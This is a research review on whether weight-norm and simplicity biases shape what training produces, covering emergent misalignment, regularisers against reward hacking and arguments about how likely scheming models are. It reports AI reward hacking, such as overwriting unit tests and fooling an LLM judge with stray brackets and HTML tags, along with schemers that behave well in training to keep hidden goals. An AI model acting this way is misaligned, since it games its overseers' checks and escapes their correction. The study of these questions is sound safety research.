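Turner and colleagues built a narrow and a general version of each of three kinds of fine-tune, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The second was a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which reads the activations along one direction and writes along another, so the size of its effect depends on the input. The third was a rank-32 adapter, which can read and write along 32 such pairs of directions.

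A steering vector is the same for every question, so later layers must limit a narrow vector's effect to medicine. Steering vectors are also the easiest of the three to measure, because they avoid the rescaling problem of LoRA adapters.

To compare efficiency, the researchers multiplied each finished fine-tune by a range of factors, which changes its norm but not its direction. They then measured the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The narrow solution usually reached its lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solution did. In all three kinds of fine-tune, the general solution had the lower loss even when each was at its best norm.

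These curves also let us compare norms at equal loss. Suppose that the narrow solution reaches its lowest loss, 1.5, at norm 12, and that the general solution reaches 1.4 at norm 10. Scaling down the general solution raises its loss, and it might pass through 1.5 at norm 7. The gap in norm at equal loss would then be 5 instead of 2. The norm of 12 is still only an upper bound on the smallest norm at which a narrow solution can reach that loss, because scaling tests only the direction that training found.

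The second test added noise. If x is the fine-tuned vector or matrix and y is a random one at right angles to it, the noisy version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y.

When y has the same norm as x, this perturbation changes the direction of x without changing its norm. x′ keeps 99.5% of the original component at ε = 0.1 and 87% at ε = 0.5. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

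This does not settle which solution has the shorter description length, because the noise is proportional to the size of the weights. If the narrow solution had the larger norm, it also received more noise in absolute terms.

Finally, Turner and colleagues continued training the narrow models without the divergence penalty, and both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, which they did not find surprising, since the penalty pushes directly against general misalignment.

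The general solution has both the lower training loss and the smaller norm, so weight decay on the adapter would favour it here. But the lower loss alone could explain the return to general misalignment, so testing the norm's influence would require repeating this step with and without weight decay.

### Why the narrow solution fits the data worse

One commenter on the post found it easy to believe that general misalignment was simpler, but asked why it should also do better at giving bad medical advice. The training data contain only medical questions, so behaviour on other subjects should not affect the loss.

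One of the post's authors suggested that the narrow model needs a kind of gate, "if the question is medical", and that an imperfect gate greatly increases cross-entropy loss. For example, if the general solution gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every question, its loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11. If the narrow solution gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the questions and 0.01 on the 5% that its gate misses, its average probability is higher, at 0.94. But its average loss is also higher, at 0.24, because the loss on each missed question is 4.6.

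The first reader doubted this because language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another reader replied that even mild uncertainty in the gate would raise the narrow model's loss. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. If the narrow model assigns a 95% probability to the question calling for bad advice, and would give the bad answer a probability of 0.90 if it does and 0.01 if it does not, the overall probability of the bad answer is 0.86 and the loss is 0.16. The general model does not depend on the subject, so its loss stays at 0.11.

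This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, most of the narrow model's extra loss should come from questions that are not clearly medical. Researchers could check this by measuring the loss on each question separately.

### The effect of the extra penalty

Another reader offered a simpler explanation. The narrow model was also trained on a second loss term, and adding a term usually makes a model worse at minimising the first. If so, its higher loss on medical advice may be only weak evidence about narrow solutions in general.

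The same objection applies to the norm. The penalty required the model to match the original chat model's probabilities on both good and bad answers, which is much stricter than requiring good advice outside medicine. Part of the extra norm may come from meeting this requirement, but the comparison had no sham constraint, so we can't tell how much.

Removing the penalty only partly answers the objection. It shows that ordinary training does not keep the model at the narrow solution it had reached. But because the model did not stay narrow, the experiment could not measure how much norm a narrow solution needs without the penalty.

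Narrow models obtained in other ways provide some independent evidence. Turner and colleagues also produced them without the divergence penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and between 15 and 25 for a rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. In the discussion, one of them reported that an adapter at layers 29 to 31 sometimes learned a narrow solution without the penalty, but it also gave little bad medical advice. Narrow solutions were therefore weak even without the penalty. Because these cases include no comparison of norms at equal loss, they are stronger evidence that narrow solutions are hard to learn than that they need a larger norm.

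Changing the learning rate during training did not produce a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they tested on more questions, so most of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, general misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They could not tell whether the runs had reached the same minimum or different ones that were equally misaligned.

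### Two harmful solutions

Both models that Turner and colleagues compare give harmful medical advice. Neither is the aligned solution, because a model that gives good medical advice does not fit the training data. If the designers wanted bad advice on medicine alone, the narrow model would be the intended solution, and the general model would fit the same data but fail elsewhere. The comparison shows that a behaviour limited to one subject needs a larger weight norm than the same behaviour everywhere, but not that misaligned behaviour needs a smaller norm than aligned behaviour.

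The way the researchers made the data may also have favoured the general solution. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a short request for subtle misalignment. One reader argued that a model can reproduce such data by adopting the attitude in that request, whereas for the narrow solution it must also learn when to apply that attitude. The reader added that, in their experience, changing a model's general style takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when the prompt contains a password.

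### A concept that the model already has

The norms in this comparison measure distance from a chat model that has already learned what harmful and reckless people say. The comparison takes as given that bad medical advice and bad political opinions lie along a single direction, and Turner and colleagues leave open how pretraining produces that direction.

They did find a sign that it is unusually effective. The general fine-tunes changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow ones, even on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply. They suggest this may be because misalignment is a well-represented concept, so a small change along its direction has large effects in later layers.

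*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* also found that fine-tuning on different narrow, harmful datasets changed the weights in fairly similar directions. Models on the straight line between the weights of two such models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. Juneja and colleagues found similar straight-line connections between text classifiers that followed the same rule.

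Nadaf looked for the shared concept in a 14-billion-weight chat model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in activations on the response therefore reflected only how the speaker was described. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains, including code and sports.

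Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data were supposed to teach, so blocking the general solution did not lead the model to learn the narrow one.

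Nadaf found no flat direction in the original model's loss that could explain why general misalignment is so easy to learn. Weights can move along a flat direction without raising the loss, but the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions in which misaligned models had moved as along comparable random ones.

The preference for general misalignment may also begin before the weight norm can affect it. Nadaf computed the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational. The insecure version raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions more, but the difference was about 7% of the effect common to both. The models' written answers did not show this difference after 375 steps, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds up, the first gradient already favours the general solution, when there is almost no fine-tuned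 weight for weight decay to shrink.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies four regimes in a simplified network, depending on how its weights are initialised, and pretraining strongly influences the fine-tuned solution in only some of them. Nadaf tested a single model that had already been through alignment training, so the reckless and cautious directions could have come from either pretraining or alignment training. Repeating Turner and colleagues' comparison at several points in a model's training would show when general misalignment becomes the solution with the smaller weight norm.

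## Does regularisation reduce reward hacking?

In most of the comparisons so far, the two solutions fit the training data about equally well, so even a weak penalty could determine which one the model learns. In reinforcement learning, a hack often earns more reward than the intended solution, as the lookup-table compiler did on the visible tests. To prevent the hack, a penalty then has to outweigh the difference in reward.

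Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.80 and needs a weight change with a squared norm of 4, while the hack earns 1.00 and needs 10. If training subtracts c for each unit of squared norm, the totals are 0.80 − 4c and 1.00 − 10c. Honest work has the higher total once c exceeds 0.20/6, or about 0.033. If the hack instead needs a squared norm of only 3, its total is higher at every c, and the gap grows as c increases.

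The penalty must also be small enough that honest work has a higher total than the starting model, which has no penalty because its weights don't change. If the starting model's reward is 0.50, honest work beats it only when c is below 0.30/4 = 0.075, so the useful range for c is 0.033 to 0.075. If its reward is 0.70, there is no useful range, because the hack has the highest total when c is below 0.03 and the starting model does when c is above 0.03.

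The four main ways to regularise a language model are weight decay, a penalty on divergence from the starting model, small adapters, and a penalty on the size of the gradient. Only weight decay directly penalises a weight norm. Unless it is applied to an adapter, it penalises the total norm of the weights, not their distance from the starting weights.

### Weight decay in language-model training

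A language model usually sees each piece of pretraining text about once, so it gains little by memorising. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights in this way. Models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 finished with a lower training loss than those without it, although a penalty that trades fit for simplicity should raise the training loss. Even without decay, there was little overfitting to prevent, because the loss on new text was almost the same as on the training text.

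Their explanation is that decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping ‖w‖ small, much as it does in batch-normalised image classifiers. AdamW takes steps of roughly fixed size, so the effective rate is about η/‖w‖, where η is the nominal step size. To test this, the researchers trained a model without decay and adjusted η throughout to match the effective rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided, but only with 32-bit arithmetic. In the less precise format that developers normally use, the runs without decay broke down, so decay also helps to keep training stable.

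D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Their language-model experiments support this for the loss, but two models with the same loss can follow different rules. For example, their image classifiers trained with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates reached the same training loss and norm, yet had different test errors.

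Weight decay in pretraining also affects how well models perform after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The decay that led to the best performance after fine-tuning was higher than the usual 0.1. In one group of models, raising decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706, but both models with more decay did better after fine-tuning. More decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, which suggests it has some regularising effect.

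One of the twelve tasks was safety training. Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety-related ones, then scored its answers to 100 harmful requests. Here too, models pretrained with more weight decay than the default learned the task better. But the models were imitating safe answers and had no reward to exploit. A model that adapts more easily to new training might also learn a hack more easily.

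In reinforcement learning itself, weight decay has very little effect because the learning rates are low. With λ = 0.1, it shrinks the weights by about 6% over a thousand steps at the GPT-2 runs' peak learning rate of 0.0006, but by only 0.05% at 0.000005, a typical rate for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights very little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of full fine-tuning moved the weights of a 14-billion-weight model by about 0.001% of their total norm. An honest and a hacking version of such a model would have almost identical total norms, so ordinary weight decay would hardly distinguish between them.

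### Penalties on divergence from the starting model

The usual regulariser in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. It normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Unlike the penalty that kept medical misalignment narrow, it applies to the task being trained. With penalty strength β, the best possible policy gives an answer with reward r a probability proportional to

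(starting probability) × exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives an honest answer 100 times as often as a hack, and the hack earns 0.20 more reward. After training to the optimum, the ratio of hacks to honest answers is exp(0.20/β)/100. This is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.02, and the two are equally common at β ≈ 0.043. The penalty can therefore keep a hack rare if the starting model rarely produces it and β is large enough relative to the reward gap.

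Under a divergence penalty, when the hack and the honest answer earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its value in the starting model, whatever β is. A norm penalty would instead favour the solution that needs less norm.

That preference may be worse than the one training would reach without the penalty. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker, which accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, reinforcement learning without a penalty cut this share to 2.5%. Each of these wrong answers was rejected on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems share the same weights, those rejections lowered its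 probability on every problem. A penalty of β = 0.3 restored the original share of wrong answers and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The result was different when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, because no problem pushed that answer's probability down. The share of wrong answers ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs, and with a larger step size it rose by about 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered. In this setting, how widely a hack works affects whether training strengthens it, even without a norm penalty.

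In a more realistic coding task, a divergence penalty prevented hacking mostly by preventing learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models could pass by defining their own test function, and 49.8% of responses did so after training without regularisation. A strong enough divergence penalty suppressed the hack but kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model. This resembles the example in which the starting model has the highest total.

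The trade-off may depend on which probabilities the penalty covers. A language model also assigns probabilities to the words of the prompt, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes to those probabilities but not to those of the response. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy on the real task was at least as good.

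A divergence penalty acts on a model's outputs, so none of these results shows how much weight norm a hack needs. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained language models on mathematics while allowing only selected adapter weights to change. When the selection was random, the weights moved about as far as in other runs, but the model's predictions hardly changed. A policy can therefore have low divergence from the starting model and still be some distance from it in weight space.

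### Small adapters

Training only a small adapter limits how the weights can change, but the limit is often too loose to matter. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-weight model on difficult mathematics problems, with adapters of different ranks. The rank-1 adapter, with 2.7 million weights, reached 79.29% accuracy, the same as rank 4 and slightly more than rank 8. The two largest adapters, of ranks 128 and 256, collapsed to below 5%.

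These runs used a single seed and did not test for hacking. But if a rank-1 adapter can store what a model learns from reinforcement learning on hard mathematics, it can probably store a simple exploit too. A rank-1 adapter was also enough to produce emergent misalignment. In addition, a low rank does not limit the size of the weight change.

### Penalising the gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the divergence penalty with one on the squared size of the gradient. Training then maximises

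J(w) − γ‖∇J(w)‖²,

where J(w) is the average reward and γ sets the strength. To find the gradient of the second term, they compute ∇J at the current weights and again after a tiny step in the direction of ∇J, and divide the difference by the size of the step. In their mathematics runs this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

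Their argument is about reward models, which are networks trained on preferences between answers to predict how good an answer is. The gradient penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. Under certain assumptions, small changes to the answers then barely change the reward either. If similar answers are similar in true quality, a reward model that scores two of them very differently must be making a mistake. A policy on a narrow peak of the reward is therefore likely to be exploiting such a mistake, and steering training towards flat maxima avoids this.

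Ackermann and colleagues put a number on the last step. Let P be the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance d of each other but differ by more than K in predicted reward, and suppose that true quality can differ by at most G over that distance, with G below K. The reward model's loss on preference comparisons then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(G))²P,

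where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For K = 3, G = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.022.

The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. An experiment on summarising Reddit posts still supports the idea. As the gradient shrank during training, the reward became less sensitive to changes in the weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. But the argument covers only mistakes that form narrow peaks. A reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region, and the researchers acknowledge that a gradient penalty could then make hacking worse.

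They compared the two penalties on three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model's score for answers to general instructions, and the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The other two were for school mathematics problems, where a program checked the answer in one case and a small language model judged it in the other. The table shows true accuracy for both.

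| Reward | Model size (billions of weights) | No penalty | Divergence penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Program | 0.5 | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

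The clearest hacking occurred with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, training reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models fooled the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty gave the higher accuracy.

The divergence penalty might have done better with more tuning. The researchers tuned its strength in the reward-model experiments but reused values from there for mathematics. They also included the penalty in the loss in its standard form. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) argues that some common versions are based on principles for estimating the divergence and overlook how the term works as a loss.

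The gradient penalty did less well against a different hack. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. After one pass through the data, the true reward, measured with the loophole removed, was 0.39 with the gradient penalty and 0.19 without it. After two passes it was zero in both cases. A loophole that works reliably may form a flat maximum, where gradients are small and the penalty therefore has little effect, but the preliminary study did not test this explanation.

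### Why a flat solution need not have a small norm

Weight decay and a gradient penalty can favour different solutions. For example, a model with one weight, w, could have two separate reward peaks, with a reward of 1 − 100(w − 1)² near the first and 1 − (w − 5)² near the second. The peaks are equally high, and weight decay favours the first because it has the smaller norm. But the first is also much sharper. Moving w by 0.1 away from the peak lowers the reward by 1.00 at the first and by 0.01 at the second. The squared gradients at those points are 400 and 0.04, so a gradient penalty favours the second peak. The gradient is zero at the exact top of either peak, but noisy training steps rarely leave the weight exactly there.

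Reducing the norm can even increase the gradient. When normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, making them ten times smaller makes their gradient ten times larger. D'Angelo and colleagues also found larger gradients at smaller weight norms in GPT-2. The success of gradient penalties is therefore not evidence that honest policies have smaller norms than hacking ones. Ackermann and colleagues also did not include weight decay in their comparison.

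### Measuring the weight change that a hack needs

No published study seems to have compared the size of the weight change in honest and hacking policies at equal reward. Deng and colleagues come closest, but they measured the direction of the change. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of change after 20 training steps and after 80. The average similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. In some layers of the hacking model it was below 0.1. However, a policy can change direction without ending up further from its starting weights. They also compared the runs at the same number of steps, when their rewards may have differed.

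A direct comparison needs a task on which honest and hacking policies can both earn full reward, and a version of that task without the exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a suitable coding environment. A program that passes all the unit tests earns 3 points, but a model can also earn 3 points by defining its own version of a function the tests rely on. The environment also has a version without this exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* comes with a similar open-source environment, in which a 4-billion-parameter model can overwrite its tests.

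The steps for a fair comparison of two classifiers could be adapted as follows.

1. Choose problems that the model can learn to solve completely. From the same starting weights, train one policy with the exploit available and one without it.
2. Use hidden tests to check which policies solve the problems and which use the exploit.
3. Run both kinds of policy in the version with the exploit, where honest solutions also earn full reward. Scale each policy's weight change up and down, and record the smallest change that earns a given reward.
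4. Continue training both kinds in that version, with and without a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and see which ones switch.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) measures the change made by adapters by multiplying out each one to get the change in every weight matrix, then taking the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. This measure is suitable for LoRA adapters because it avoids their rescaling problem.

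This design avoids the main confound in the comparison of narrow and general misalignment, since neither policy needs a divergence penalty to stay honest or keep hacking. Training time could still bias the result, because the weights of a policy that takes longer to learn may change more than necessary. Taking the smallest weight change from many runs of each kind would reduce this bias.

Reinforcement learning complicates the fourth step because it can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. An honest policy that never tries the hack will stay honest even if hacking needs a much smaller weight change. Before this step, researchers should therefore give each policy a small, equal chance of producing the other kind of solution.

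The result probably depends on how hard the problems are. If the starting model can already solve them, honest solutions need no weight change, so a penalty on distance from the starting weights favours them. If the problems are hard, honest solutions may require new skills, while the same replacement function passes the tests on every problem. The penalty would then favour the hack if it needs the smaller weight change, which it could.

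## How far do such measurements support claims about what training will produce?

A model that hacks its reward fails hidden tests, so researchers can tell it from an honest one. A schemer, which behaves well in training to serve a hidden goal, may pass every test its designers can set. An aligned model would pass them too, so inductive biases would determine whether training produces a schemer or an aligned model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a path to scheming whose likelihood ranges from "very unlikely to plausible", depending partly on those biases. People have argued about these biases mostly in terms of simplicity, without measuring weight norms.

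### The argument from simpler goals

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that all understand their designers' objective and score perfectly in training. The first has that objective built in. The second has only a pointer to it, such as an instruction to do whatever a certain person says. The third is a schemer, which has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that training does not change it.

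Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a search procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same world model and search procedure, so they differ mainly in how long their goal's description is. A built-in objective has to include everything the designers care about, and a pointer has to pick out the right source of instructions in every situation. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. The simplest schemer's goal stays equally simple however complicated the designers' objective becomes, so a bias towards simplicity should eventually favour the schemer. Hubinger also gives a counting version of the argument, in which schemers are more likely because many different goals can lead to scheming.

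He does not know how large the advantage is. Designers might overcome a 10-bit advantage (odds of about 1,000 to 1) with something as modest as combining several models, but a 10,000-bit advantage might require very different training methods.

### How much a simpler goal could save

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) notes that "simplicity" can mean the length of a program that does what the network does, or the number of weights the network uses to do it. Program length depends on the programming language. The number of weights is more directly connected to training, because weights that a goal does not need can be used to earn reward. Weight norm differs from both measures, and it can be smaller for a solution that uses more weights. Ten weights of 0.1 have a squared norm of 0.1, while a single weight of 1 has a squared norm of 1.

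A schemer that imitates an honest model has to understand honesty, so both models need the concept in their world models. The schemer can use fewer parameters only for turning a concept into a goal. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell them all apart, so efficient labels average at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter and the simplest aligned goal has a label of about average length, a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters than an honest model, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

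Carlsmith offers this as a rough intuition, and the saving looks much larger in Hubinger's terms. If training picked models with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus their length, a saving of 50 bits would multiply the schemer's odds by 2⁵⁰, however many parameters the model had. Carlsmith does not assume that training works like this. He also notes that a very strong simplicity bias has the odd implication that schemers should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. If the simplest goal were to maximise hydrogen, even a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, and he doubts that it would.

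Scheming also takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether to stop behaving well yet. Carlsmith supposes that a model performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that working out the need for good behaviour takes 10 of them, or about 0.1% of its computation. He compares this with a deliberately generous estimate that a simpler goal needs a million fewer parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, although the first percentage measures computation and the second measures parameters.

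Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but holds that their extra reasoning happens in the activations and adds nothing to the weights. Carlsmith suspects that this reasoning may need weights of its own. Hubinger also doubts that designers can rely on a preference for speed, because in a translation experiment the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data. In this argument, Hubinger treats a small number of parameters as a sign of speed, whereas Carlsmith treats it as a sign of simplicity.

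Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat simplicity, counting and speed as "implicit priors" that act alongside the reward a motivation earns. They note that simplicity arguments usually concern the goal alone, not all the weights that produce the behaviour. Weight norm covers all the weights, so a schemer with a simpler goal could have the larger norm if its extra reasoning adds more to the norm than the simpler goal takes away.

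### Would the same argument predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that arguments of this form would also predict that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training set. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks generalise.

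They also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitted network can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, so by the same reasoning a bias towards simplicity should favour overfitting.

In the discussion below the essay, Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function does not seem simple. He defends counting as a way to reason when little else is known. Suppose Bob eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should give a Chinese restaurant a substantial probability. That probability barely changes on learning that Bob also plays golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about which solutions training favours would quickly outweigh the count.

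Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope count functions, whereas he counts programs, written as endless strings of random bits. A 20-bit program makes up 2⁻²⁰ of all strings, because the bits after the first 20 can be anything. Suppose memorising takes 40 bits to store the training answers and m more to choose answers to new problems. There are 2ᵐ such programs, each making up 2⁻⁽⁴⁰⁺ᵐ⁾ of all strings, so together they make up 2⁻⁴⁰, whatever m is. A general rule of 20 bits is then about a million times as likely as memorising, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

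To apply this to scheming, suppose that an aligned goal takes *a* bits, that giving a model some long-term goal takes *l* bits, and that specifying which one takes *b* more. Together, the schemers have a share of 2^−*l*. If *l* is smaller than *a*, schemers are more likely than aligned models, even if every schemer's goal, at *l* + *b* bits, is longer than the aligned goal.

Belrose answers that giving short programs exponentially more weight is a strong assumption, and that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow it. Hubinger's version avoids the comparison with overfitting, but nobody has measured l or a, and measuring weight norms would not give their values. Musat's theorem about norm and program length holds only in the limit, so it cannot be used to detect a difference of tens of bits.

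### Why a smaller norm may not decide the outcome

Even if researchers trained schemers and aligned models and found that the schemers had smaller weight norms at equal loss, they would still have several reasons to doubt that ordinary training produces schemers.

The measured norms are only upper bounds on the smallest norm that a schemer or an aligned model needs, and there are very many possible models of both kinds. Hubinger's argument is about the simplest schemer with any goal at all. Researchers who train schemers with three or four chosen goals may miss a goal that needs a far smaller norm, and they may also miss aligned models with smaller norms. Researchers have proved lower bounds for linear classifiers and a few small networks, but not for large language models.

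Training may also settle on a solution before the norm has much effect. Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that training runs end at much the same solution whatever path they take. He leans slightly towards this view, partly because of grokking, but considers the case where the outcome depends on which solution is easiest to reach. A model whose goal is to get gold coins in the current episode could become a schemer through one small change, if that goal lost its time limit, and its training score would improve at once. After that, its goal would no longer affect its score, so only regularisation would still act on the goal.

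Weight decay could break this kind of tie, but its effect on scheming is unclear. Carlsmith points out that if training keeps simplifying a schemer's goal, scheming does not protect the goal, and a model that knew this would have less reason to scheme. Weight decay may also be too slow to matter, because reinforcement learning uses low learning rates.

Small differences in loss can outweigh a small difference in simplicity. If a schemer were 50 bits simpler than an aligned model, its advantage would be about 35 nats, or 0.000035 nats per example over a million training examples. The aligned model could make up for this by giving each correct answer a probability of 90.003% instead of 90%. Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's simpler goal and its extra reasoning could both matter less than choices such as when to stop training.

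Models do not always reach the lowest loss or the highest reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), however, argues that inductive biases may lead training to simple, misaligned solutions even when only aligned behaviour fits the data best.

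### Networks pushed towards a larger norm

Even when a small norm and a good outcome occur together, the norm may not be the cause. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested whether weight decay helps image classifiers because it makes their weights small. They replaced the squared-norm penalty with a multiple of

|‖w‖² − μ²|,

which pulls the norm towards μ instead of zero. To choose μ, they trained a network with weight decay, recorded its final norm and went slightly above it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over ten runs.

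| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Larger target norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.40% | 94.76% | 94.99% |
| DenseNet-40 | 90.78% | 92.26% | 92.46% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.84% | 93.64% | 93.64% |
| ResNet-20 without batch normalisation | 10.00% | 91.42% | 91.55% |
| Four-layer plain network | 58.88% | 58.95% | 59.13% |

The larger target did at least as well as weight decay in every network. The gain for ResNet-18 was larger on images without the usual normalisation of pixel values, from 94.06% to 94.86%. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that weight decay's benefits probably do not come from small norms being better.

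The weight norm is not very informative for the first three networks because they use batch normalisation. It is more informative for the last two, but their gains of 0.13 and 0.18 percentage points are only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

The new penalty still restricts the norm. If two solutions have the same norm μ, the one that produces stronger correct outputs has the lower loss, so training can still favour the more efficient solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ranking finished networks by norm, but it does not refute Varma and colleagues' account of efficiency. It also used only ordinary test images, so it did not test for shortcuts.

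### Training that drives norms to infinity

Without a penalty, gradient descent can even move away from every solution with a small norm. Razin and Cohen (2020) prove this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* for a linear network that completes a two-by-two matrix, representing it as a product of two or more weight matrices. The top row is (x, 1) and the bottom row is (1, 0). The training data contain every entry except x, so any value of x fits them. The usual matrix norms are all smallest at x = 0.

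Suppose the network's current matrix has top row (x, p) and bottom row (q, r). For at least half of the possible random starts, x grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. Training brings p and q close to 1 and r close to 0, but under the assumptions of the proof the determinant, xr − pq, never changes sign. If it starts positive, xr must stay above pq, which is about 1, so the absolute value of x must exceed about 1/|r|. When r has fallen to 0.01, for example, x must be above about 100.

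The weights also have to grow. The smallest total squared norm of two weight matrices that produce the completed matrix is 4 at x = 0 and about 200 at x = 100.

As x grows, the matrix approaches a rank-1 matrix, in which one row is a multiple of the other. Razin and Cohen suggest that training may minimise rank instead of norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) had already suggested that no simple norm describes what such networks favour, and proposed studying the path training takes. However, low rank is not a reliable guide in image classifiers. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered the rank of a ResNet-18's weight matrices, its accuracy was 94.44%, slightly below the 94.66% from ordinary training.

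The theorem applies to linear networks trained without weight decay, in infinitely small steps, from weights that start out balanced between layers. Any weight decay would stop x from growing without limit, because the penalty would eventually exceed the remaining loss. So the theorem shows that gradient descent alone need not minimise any norm, but not that weight decay fails to favour a smaller one.

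### Later evidence on norm as a cause

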